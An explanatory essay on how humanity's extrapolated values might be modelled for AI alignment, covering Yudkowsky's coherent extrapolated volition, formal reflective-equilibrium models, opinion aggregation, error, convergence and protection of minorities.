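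The distance of an extrapolated wish is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Researchers could test a short-distance estimate by explaining it to a sample of people and asking whether they agree. A deliberative poll might partly test a medium-distance estimate, but no present-day survey could test a long-distance one, because respondents wouldn't understand it.

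When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open instead of guessing, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. A model that always gives a percentage doesn't meet his requirements, because it can never return "no reliable answer".

Yudkowsky would also demand stronger evidence for pushing people toward something than for preventing a loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

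These ideas are far from a finished method. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and gave no numerical limits for them. Within days of writing the essay, he also doubted whether the rules for how much agreement an action needs should be fixed at the start.

### Who belongs to the starting population

To estimate extrapolated values, a simplified model needs six parts: a starting population, a reflection step, an interaction step, a filter on illegitimate influence, a way to combine views, and an estimate of error.

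Yudkowsky would start with all the people alive today and let them decide, after extrapolation, whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are a problem because a six-month-old has no wish to grow into an adult. If the AI extrapolated each infant's wishes separately and acted on them, the infant might never become recognisably human. This is one of his reasons for starting from the wishes of humanity as a whole, which include other people's wishes for the infant. He raises the same problem for people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease.

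Leaving animals out of the starting population makes their protection depend on how much people would care about them after reflection. Most readers would reject a procedure that consulted only men, even if men might come to care equally about women. Defenders of including animals can make the same objection. But extrapolating an animal's wishes is even harder than extrapolating an infant's, since it is unclear what a pig would want if it "knew more".

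A modeller would probably start from surveys, which leave out many people. For instance, according to Strimling and colleagues, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart provide trends in views on adultery for only 37 countries.

### Reflection as a calculation

Philosophers have a method that could serve as the reflection step. A person compares their moral judgements with general principles and revises both until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a formal model. It scores each combination of judgements and principles on three qualities:

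score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account is how closely the principles' implications match the judgements. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness is high when the person has kept their original judgements. The weights are the ones Beisbart and colleagues used in their main examples.

The calculation alternates between finding the best-scoring principles for a fixed set of judgements and finding the best-scoring judgements for those principles. It stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of principles and judgements.

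One of their examples starts with two possible principles and five abstract sentences that a person accepts. The table below replaces the abstract sentences with moral claims. The model has two equally good solutions, and random choices determine which one the person reaches.

| Claim | At the start | Solution based on tradition | Solution based on avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever harms nobody is permissible | No view | Reject | Accept |
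| People should live as tradition prescribes | No view | Accept | Reject |
| Playing video games is permissible | Accept | No view | Accept |
| Unmarried cohabitation is permissible | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Marrying is permissible | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Mocking dead ancestors in private is wrong | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Adults must support their elderly parents | Accept | Accept | No view |

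An agent can thus reach a view that it did not start with and that nobody suggested to it, which is impossible under averaging. But the example is also worrying. The person's original judgements contradict both principles, since the person accepts cohabitation, which tradition condemns, and objects to mocking ancestors, which harms nobody. The person still adopts one of the principles, because systematicity has more than half the weight. Someone could reasonably keep all five judgements and conclude that neither principle is right.

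Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting judgements. In 95% of cases, it stopped at a combination with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, or about 71% of all cases, the principles also implied every judgement and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%, or about 57% of all cases. These results show that the procedure usually reaches a combination with the highest possible score, but not that real people reflect this way or that they should.

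Some philosophers complain that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it starts from people's existing judgements. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight is given to faithfulness to those judgements. This is true of their model, so a modeller who chooses the weights partly chooses how radically people's views will change. The modeller could ask people how they would weigh faithfulness against the model's other criteria, although their answers might also change on reflection.

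The model treats all of a person's judgements as equally firm. It also fixes the list of claims, and the logical links between them, in advance. Beisbart and colleagues say that adding different strengths of commitment would be straightforward. Longer lists are harder to handle because a person can accept, reject or have no view on each claim. Seven claims allow 2,187 combinations of judgements, and 30 allow about 200 trillion.

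*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who consider cases one at a time, as people do when they meet new thought experiments. If an intuition conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can drop the intuition, revise the principle or postpone the case. Every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium, but different agents rarely reach the same one (see "Would extrapolated moral views converge, and should the result carry authority?").

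### Interaction and illegitimate influence

The agents also have to talk to one another, and the order of reflection and conversation can change the outcome. Suppose that Mira rates cohabitation 0.9 and Tom rates it 0.3, and that they listen only to people within 0.5 of their own view. If Tom first learns a fact that moves him to 0.5, he and Mira can talk and agree on 0.7. If they try to talk first, they ignore each other, and they still disagree after Tom learns the fact and moves to 0.5.

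The filter affects whom people listen to. In the earlier averaging example, Tom gave Mira's view a weight of 0.4, Mira gave his 0.2, and they ended at 0.7. If Tom realised that half of his deference came from being impressed by her wealth, and rejected that half, they would end at 0.6. To apply such a filter to a population, researchers would have to find out why people defer to others and which of those reasons the people themselves would endorse.

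June Ku proposes a general rule for this in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which gives a formal account of extrapolated values as computer code. The account assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it. The program first finds the decision procedure that best explains how each person's brain works. It then simulates all the ways that person could continue to develop and combines the values of these possible future selves.

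A future self has more weight if it is more likely, if it better satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if it is still recognisably the same person. Ku treats a change in values as a distortion if it comes from anything other than those standards, such as noise, bias or mere association.

A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answers that each person's own standards determine which it is. This avoids imposing the modeller's taste, but social influence can shape those standards too. If a man grew up in a sect and sincerely believes that he should defer to its leader, the filter may leave the leader's influence in place.

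Ku's code is more a definition than a usable program. About 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, and Ku said that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing machines. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku suggests that a scaled-down version would make its best guess from data about people rather than from brain scans. Ku still considers an exact definition important because an AI needs a precise target to approximate.

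### Combining people's views

Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote and suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. If we rate strength from 0 to 1 and multiply it by the percentage of people who hold the preference, a 60% majority with a strength of 0.1 scores 6 and a 10% minority with a strength of 0.8 scores 8. Arbital gives the example of animal protection, where a small group that strongly opposes cruelty could prevail if most people would gain little from hurting animals.

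Turning a forecast of moral opinion into an estimate of extrapolated values requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which the yes-or-no models of moral opinion leave out. Ku's first version used only each person's ranking of outcomes. A commenter pointed out that such a ranking doesn't show whether a person prefers a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that people would have to rank gambles as well.

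Giving strong preferences more weight can also reward malice. In one method, people negotiate, and a randomly chosen person decides everything if they fail to agree. Suppose 99% of people want an outcome worth 1 to everyone else, and the other 1% want to inflict an outcome worth −100. Failure to agree would be worth an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority. The majority would be better off giving the 1% control of everything in exchange for a promise not to harm anyone. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation and accepts it as sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

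A modeller could also keep changing the method until it gave a result they liked. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at designing the extrapolation, and thought even one failure should make them rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

### How a small error can reverse the result

The error estimate matters most when a small imbalance in a model leads to an extreme outcome. In moral argument theory, the view with the better individualizing arguments keeps gaining support until everyone holds it, as "Can the exchange of moral arguments explain which way opinion moves?" explains. The direction of change depends only on whether the argument advantage is positive or negative.

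Suppose researchers measure an advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. To allow for the uncertainty, a modeller draws thousands of possible values from a bell curve centred on 0.05 and runs the model with each. About 16% of the values are below zero, so everyone ends up rejecting the practice in about 16% of runs and accepting it in the other 84%. Average acceptance across the runs is therefore 84%, although each run ends at either 0% or 100%. If the modeller had decided to report an answer only when 95% of runs agreed, they would report "no reliable answer".

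The same error has little effect on a short-term forecast. Under the formula fitted to American surveys, with time measured in years, a view that starts with 50% support would have 53% after ten years if its advantage were 0.05, and 47% if it were −0.05. After 500 years, the figures would be 99.8% and 0.2%.

The problem grows when an estimate covers many issues. For ten such issues with independent errors, the chance of getting all ten directions right would be about 18%.

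Several real issues have advantages this close to zero. In the global study by Strimling and colleagues, the advantage was 0.01 for the view that lying can be justified and 0.07 for the view that adultery can be justified. About 215 people rated the arguments on each issue. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.034. The chance that the measured advantage has the wrong sign would then be 38% for lying and 2% for adultery.

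Yet the odds of accepting adultery fell by about 22% per decade. On a second survey programme's question about whether extramarital sex is wrong, the permissive side had a larger advantage in participants' ratings (0.13), but opinion barely moved. More raters would not fix these failures, because the main uncertainty is whether argument advantage determines the direction of change at all.

Strimling and colleagues' statistical analysis gives a rough idea of the size of this uncertainty. An advantage of 0.05 corresponds to a rise of only about 0.02 in log odds per decade, but trends on individual issues typically differ from the prediction by about 0.20. If those differences persisted, the chance of predicting the wrong direction would be about 45% instead of 16%.

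Some of the differences may come from influences that an extrapolation should leave out, such as a passing scare. Others may reflect good reasons that aren't captured in the argument scores. To tell them apart, a modeller would need to know why opinion on each issue moved, and then judge whether people would endorse being influenced in that way. Until then, the model can't reliably estimate extrapolated views on adultery or lying.

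### Could the simulated people matter morally?

Limited computing power is one reason to simplify a model of humanity. Another is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, in which case running it could harm someone.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses this possibility in connection with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone chooses whether to take one box or two after a predictor has forecast their choice. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the person, the simulated person will presumably cease to exist soon after deciding. It is also unclear how to count such people. For example, if two identical simulations contain two conscious beings, does one computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also contain two?

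Extrapolation could create many simulated people. Yudkowsky describes the ideal result as what people would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. If a modeller simulated 1,000 people in full detail for fifty years and repeated the run 1,000 times to measure the spread, the simulations would contain fifty million years of life. Some of that life would probably include grief, illness and cruelty, since the simulated people are supposed to influence one another as real people do.

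An agent that consists of one number and a rule for updating it is very unlikely to be conscious, and an equation for the share of supporters contains no agents at all. But models this simple can't represent someone thinking through a new argument. The reflective equilibrium model is a partial compromise, because its agents revise their principles but have nothing like a whole human mind.

Yudkowsky thought that ruling out conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, but leave its predictions about humanity as a whole accurate enough to use. He suggested that most of the fine detail about individuals might only add to the spread, and that even a very crude model might get some things right. But he worried that the restriction could bias the results or prevent the AI from extrapolating people's views on certain questions, such as which simulations count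 as conscious. A modeller would need to answer that question before running a detailed simulation, even though people's considered answer is one of the things the simulation is meant to find.

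## Would extrapolated moral views converge, and should the result carry authority?

Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), counts humanity's extrapolated wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". A modeller could look for a single set of extrapolated values if reflection brought people's views together, but if it drove them apart, someone would have to choose among many sets or arrange a compromise. Convergence can also be partial. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) warns against assuming that Yudkowsky's proposal requires, or would produce, universal agreement on every issue.

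### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith argued for convergence in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He described a fully rational person as one who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together. Smith claimed that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. He was fairly confident that they would, because moral argument tends to bring people into agreement.

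Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that agreement means little until we know how specific it is. Two people may share a general desire to listen to music, or a specific one to hear the same Rolling Stones album very loud. Even if all rational people want a good life, that wouldn't settle any moral dispute. The yes-or-no models described earlier have the same weakness, because two agents might both count as accepting assisted dying when one would allow it only for the terminally ill and the other for any adult.

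Tastes also differ, but Smith answered that people can still agree about what anyone with a given taste should do. A beer drinker, for example, can agree that a wine lover has reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel points out that this answer fails for ideals, which people can hold even for situations where their desires would be different. The philosopher Allan Gibbard disliked spinach but would have been willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he opposed cruelty even if he came to want it. For Smith's full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

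Smith's requirement of unanimity also makes his account fragile. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who has no wish to spare people outside his organisation. If even one such person could be fully rational, Smith's account would imply that there are no moral facts. Sobel sees no need for the requirement, since his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it whether or not others like it. A modeller doesn't need unanimity either, because 99% agreement would still be useful to know.

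Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now calls his earlier approach a dead end. He instead argues from the nature of agency that any reflective being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it is subject to moral requirements. If he is right, those requirements hold regardless of what a simulation of social influence predicts.

### Shared psychology, better information and past agreement

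People's moral views might converge simply because people are alike. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), evolution gave humans a moral sense that helped small groups cooperate and raise children. The paper adds that even without objective moral truths, values could converge if certain values help any agent flourish.

But people who are alike in daily life may want very different worlds. The online essay *CEV* imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies reveal little about whether they are rude or kind to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and most about what they would do with unlimited power. Each one's ideal world might be terrible for the others, in which case they would agree less as the extrapolation went further. A commenter on the essay replies that a good extrapolation would ask how people would respond to actually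 living in these worlds, which might rid a Marxist of some illusions about a Marxist society. Even then, the four might not choose the same society.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares reflection to walking. People who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. In a simple version, two people start at the same point on a line and each repeatedly take a step of length 1 left or right at random. The typical distance between them after n steps is √(2n), which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If something also draws each of them a tenth of the way back to the starting point before every step, the typical distance never exceeds about 3.2. Shared psychology favours convergence only if it keeps exerting such a pull during reflection, rather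 than just giving people a shared starting point.

Correcting factual errors would remove some disagreement, since two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from legalising it. Other disputes would remain. *Ideal disagreement* (2010) imagines two flawless reasoners who start from different basic assumptions, for example about whether the badness of pain varies with the phases of the moon. Neither has made a mistake by their own standards, so further reasoning won't bring them to agree.

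Forethought gives a more realistic example. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure makes a life good, and another thinks only satisfied preferences do. Both can support curing diseases, since health serves either aim. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for lives of undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find nearly worthless. Much of today's agreement may similarly concern things that are useful for almost any goal.

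Another problem with Smith's appeal to past agreement is that people often agree under pressure. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. Mormons conformed outwardly at first, but most now sincerely disapprove of the practice.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a deep shared objective that people would discover if they cleared up their misunderstandings. They argue that societies contain real conflicts that no argument can remove, and that people live together through norms, laws and other ways of resolving conflict. They fear that a search for shared values will end with one group imposing its own. Their account undermines the argument from past agreement, because people can live together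 peacefully without agreeing about what matters. It doesn't prove that the conflicts would survive reflection, since the societies we can observe have never been fully informed or free from pressure.

Direct evidence is scarce for the same reason. The notice for Canal-U's lecture *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement* mentions studies of different cultural groups suggesting that moral disagreement would persist even among rational, impartial and informed people. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* likewise argues that reflective equilibrium probably doesn't produce convergence. Both conclusions require inferring what ideal people would believe from what imperfect people believe.

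Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. It argues that human nature constrains people too loosely to bring everyone to the same precise view of the best future, so either something about the world leads very different minds to the same view or almost nobody converges. This argument depends on counting only agreement on a precise view as convergence, since people who disagree about which experiences are best could still agree that slavery is wrong.

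### How the order of arguments can matter

Even one person's reflection might have several possible endpoints. In the 1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised theories that define a person's good by what they would want with full information. One difficulty is that a single person may be unable to have some kinds of knowledge together. Someone who has lived in a large city can't know what a secluded religious life is like for a person who has known nothing else. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, which Forethought cites, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that reading a book or having an experience early may change how a person responds to everything after it.

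Suppose Nadia rates assisted dying at 0.5, on a scale from 0 ("never permissible") to 1 ("always permissible"). The argument that people should control their own deaths supports a rating of 0.8, and the argument that vulnerable patients will feel pressure to die supports 0.2. If an argument supports a rating within 0.35 of her own, Nadia moves halfway toward that rating. Otherwise, she dismisses the argument.

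If she hears about control first, she moves to 0.65. The argument about pressure is now 0.45 away, so she dismisses it. Each time she hears the argument about control again, she moves closer to 0.8. If she hears about pressure first, she moves to 0.35, dismisses the argument about control and ends up near 0.2. Once she has moved either way, hearing both arguments again in any order won't bring her back.

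Other rules produce different order effects from the same two arguments:

| How Nadia responds | Control first | Pressure first |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses distant arguments, hears both repeatedly | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Moves halfway toward every argument, hears each once | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Averages her first view with both arguments | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the first rule the earlier argument wins, under the second the later one has more effect, and under the third the order doesn't matter. But the third rule treats the arguments as equally good, and a person who reflects well should be able to discover that one of them is better, so ignoring order isn't enough to make a rule rational.

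*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes changing goals as a path through a space of possible goals, which may have one point where paths settle, several, or none. The first rule produces two such points, 0.2 and 0.8. Anyone who starts below 0.45 ends at 0.2 and anyone who starts above 0.55 ends at 0.8, regardless of the order in which they hear the arguments. The order decides the outcome only for people who start between those values. If a population's initial views were spread evenly over the scale, the starting view would determine the outcome for 90% of people and the order of arguments for the other 10%.

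The order in which people hear arguments can also create false consensus. If 1,000 people all start at 0.5 and the same newspaper gives them the argument about control first, they all end near 0.8. A modeller might mistake this for convergence on the better-supported view. Shuffling the order separately for each person would reveal the mistake, because about half would then end near 0.2.

More elaborate models, such as the reflective equilibrium models of Beisbart and colleagues and of Baumgaertner and Lassiter, also have multiple endpoints. But researchers haven't measured how often the order in which real people consider arguments would change the conclusions they reach after long reflection.

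### When agreement between models is informative

A modeller can get convergence by choosing a rule that guarantees it. Moral argument theory and DeGroot's averaging both lead to agreement, while Friedkin and Johnsen's rule preserves disagreement. Running one of these models therefore adds little to what its rule already implies about convergence.

If very different rules give the same answer, that answer depends less on any one rule, but the models must also start from different opinions. Under averaging, copying, stubbornness or bounded confidence, no agent can leave the range of starting views, so if every agent began by accepting slavery, every agent would still accept it at the end under all four rules. A better test would vary the rules, starting views, social networks and order of arguments, and would include new facts and arguments. Testing every combination of four rules, five sets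 of starting views, five networks and ten orders would require 1,000 runs, which is easy with simple agents.

Such a test can at least sort moral questions by how easily their answers change. If nearly all the runs reject slavery but divide evenly over assisted dying, the modeller has some reason to treat the answer on slavery as more secure. If the runs disagree about assisted dying only when the order of arguments changes, researchers would know to study how that order affects people's views.

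Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy, has suggested a far more ambitious version that would use a large amount of computing power to simulate many different civilizations and study the distribution of their philosophical conclusions. He doesn't trust any single starting point, himself included, because a person or a whole society could be stuck in an error of reasoning. He would begin with simple statistics, such as what share of civilizations think they have solved ethics, how many clusters their answers form, and which kinds of civilization reach which answers. He would avoid reading the arguments at first, in case some were persuasive but unsound.

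One objection is that anybody who trusts an AI to pick out good reasoning from the simulations could just ask it to reason well instead. Counting conclusions requires less trust, but the counts depend on which civilizations the modeller includes. Suppose 80% of simulated societies with scarce food come to accept infanticide, compared with 30% of those with plenty. If the two kinds are equally common, overall acceptance is 55%. If nine in ten have scarce food, it is 75%. Neither total is much evidence about whether infanticide is acceptable, but the difference between the groups suggests that societies' conclusions about it depend on their circumstances.

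The civilizations may also be less varied than they look. If the outcomes of n simulations have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the simulations provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 civilizations provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Simulations that all run on the same language model could easily be that correlated.

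### Does a changed version of you have authority over you?

Suppose a reliable model predicts that Nadia would oppose assisted dying after long reflection. If she supports it now only because she wrongly believes that doctors can't control pain, she has good reason to take the prediction seriously, because it points to an error she would want to correct.

Her reason is weaker if reflection would change her beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain that wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. It can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith understands, and he would feel safer creating a world of happy puppies. The larger mind may have discovered something precious, or its tastes may just have become alien to him.

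To decide which, we would need to know what kind of reflection counts. Carlsmith doubts that facts about the world can settle this, because they don't determine how much weight to give simple principles relative to intuitions. Nadia could choose the procedure herself, but she may be undecided or mistaken about it. She could defer to the procedure her reflective self would choose, but that requires deciding which reflective self to ask. Approving of the procedure after going through it wouldn't be enough to justify it, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

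Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how far to defer to such imagined selves, which makes extrapolated values more like advice than commands. People can still learn from these selves, since even selves that disagree about a great deal might all regard a life devoted to eating bricks as a mistake.

Forethought expects many people to reject such advice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after ages of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers instead, yet still buy the present. A short explanation might not persuade them either, just as it would be hard to persuade a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters.

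A lack of convergence doesn't prove that there is no right answer. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends the view that fully informed people with no failings in their reasoning could still disagree about morality without moral truth being relative. If so, and extrapolated views on assisted dying split 60 to 40, the minority could be right, and we couldn't find out by counting extrapolated selves.

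### Which influences make a change illegitimate?

Most people would exclude brainwashing from reflection and include learning facts, but many influences lie between the two. Carlsmith considers a test on which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who can convince an audience of anything fails this test, but so does growing up in a particular family, since most children would have loved a different family as much. The test also misses manipulative messages that work because of their content.

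Another test comes from a commenter in the discussion of *CEV*, who considers heroin addiction. We might remove the desire for heroin from someone's extrapolated wishes because they would be glad afterwards to have lost it. But someone who lost all concern for other people might also be glad, since they would no longer see the point of caring.

A stricter rule would count a change only if the person approved of it both before and after. This would exclude a novel that turned altruists into egoists, because an altruist wouldn't want to become an egoist. It would also let a slaveholder exclude a former slave's memoir because he doesn't want to become an abolitionist. A modeller could instead require people to hear certain facts and testimony even if they don't want to, but would then have to defend that choice without claiming merely to follow people's wishes. Ku's proposal faces the same difficulty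 when a person's standards rule out the testimony.

### What happens to minorities?

A simplified model can understate how strongly a small group will hold to its view. Suppose 99% of people rate a practice 0.8, while the 1% who suffer from it rate it 0. If everyone gives everyone's view equal weight, DeGroot's rule brings the whole population, including the victims, to the average of about 0.79. The model would therefore predict that the victims come to accept their own mistreatment.

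A model could track the victims as a separate group with only one more number, but the modeller has to know that the group exists and that the practice affects it differently. The number also wouldn't determine how much the victims' objection should count, since a 1% minority could have a far greater stake in the outcome than everyone else together.

Forethought regards partial agreement followed by trade as a more realistic path to a very good future than universal convergence. In one of the essay's examples, most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a small group wants to create as much total wellbeing as possible. Both would be nearly satisfied if the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had the other reachable galaxies. Groups with similar values can be harder to satisfy, because they may want the same things. For example, two religions that each want their own god worshipped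 everywhere have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

Bargaining has its own dangers. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* also points out that bargains reflect power. Two states might avoid a war by dividing what they are fighting over according to each side's chance of winning, so a state with a 10% chance would get roughly a tenth. Both could be better off than if they went to war, but the division could still be unfair.

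Simon May has argued that moral disagreement never gives people a principled reason to compromise in politics, only practical ones such as stability. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* argues against him. If May is right, a compromise between extrapolated views may be a sensible way to avoid conflict, but people would have no principled reason to accept it.

### Acting only where extrapolations agree

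One response to all these doubts is to act on extrapolated views only where they agree and to leave other choices to the people concerned. To protect minorities, the test could require agreement within each group as well as overall. For example, suppose 97% of a population supports a policy, but 60% of a group that makes up 4% of the population rejects it. The policy would meet an overall requirement of 95% but fail a separate requirement for each group.

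Such a rule also protects existing injustices. If abolishing slavery required 95% agreement and the extrapolated views of 6% of people still favoured slavery, it would continue. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent a loss than to push people toward a particular outcome. But abolition both prevents harm to slaves and forces a new way of life on slaveholders, so someone has to decide which of these effects determines the level of agreement required.

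*Position* proposes fixed constraints that even unanimous extrapolated wishes couldn't override, including honesty and obedience to law. An AI under these constraints wouldn't deceive people for their own good, even if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. Within the constraints, people would be free to pursue different values. The constraints guard against errors in the extrapolation, but they give the people who write them an authority that the extrapolation doesn't have. A requirement to obey the law, for example, would have forbidden helping slaves escape where the law required their return.

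The people concerned could also decide how much guidance they want. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that others impose on them. On this approach, Nadia could ask an AI to help her live up to her considered values, while her neighbour could ask it only to follow instructions. Consent is less helpful when one person's choice affects others, such as if Nadia's neighbour wants to keep animals in cruel conditions.

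In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself toward a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. It would probably include a low risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views and careful collective decisions. Participants in the discussion of *CEV* consider giving each community its own extrapolated values, which would let incompatible ways of life continue side by side. They worry that an AI might make this arrangement permanent before anyone learned of a reason to reject it. Children born into a community that punished doubt, for instance, might never get to reflect on whether they wanted to leave.
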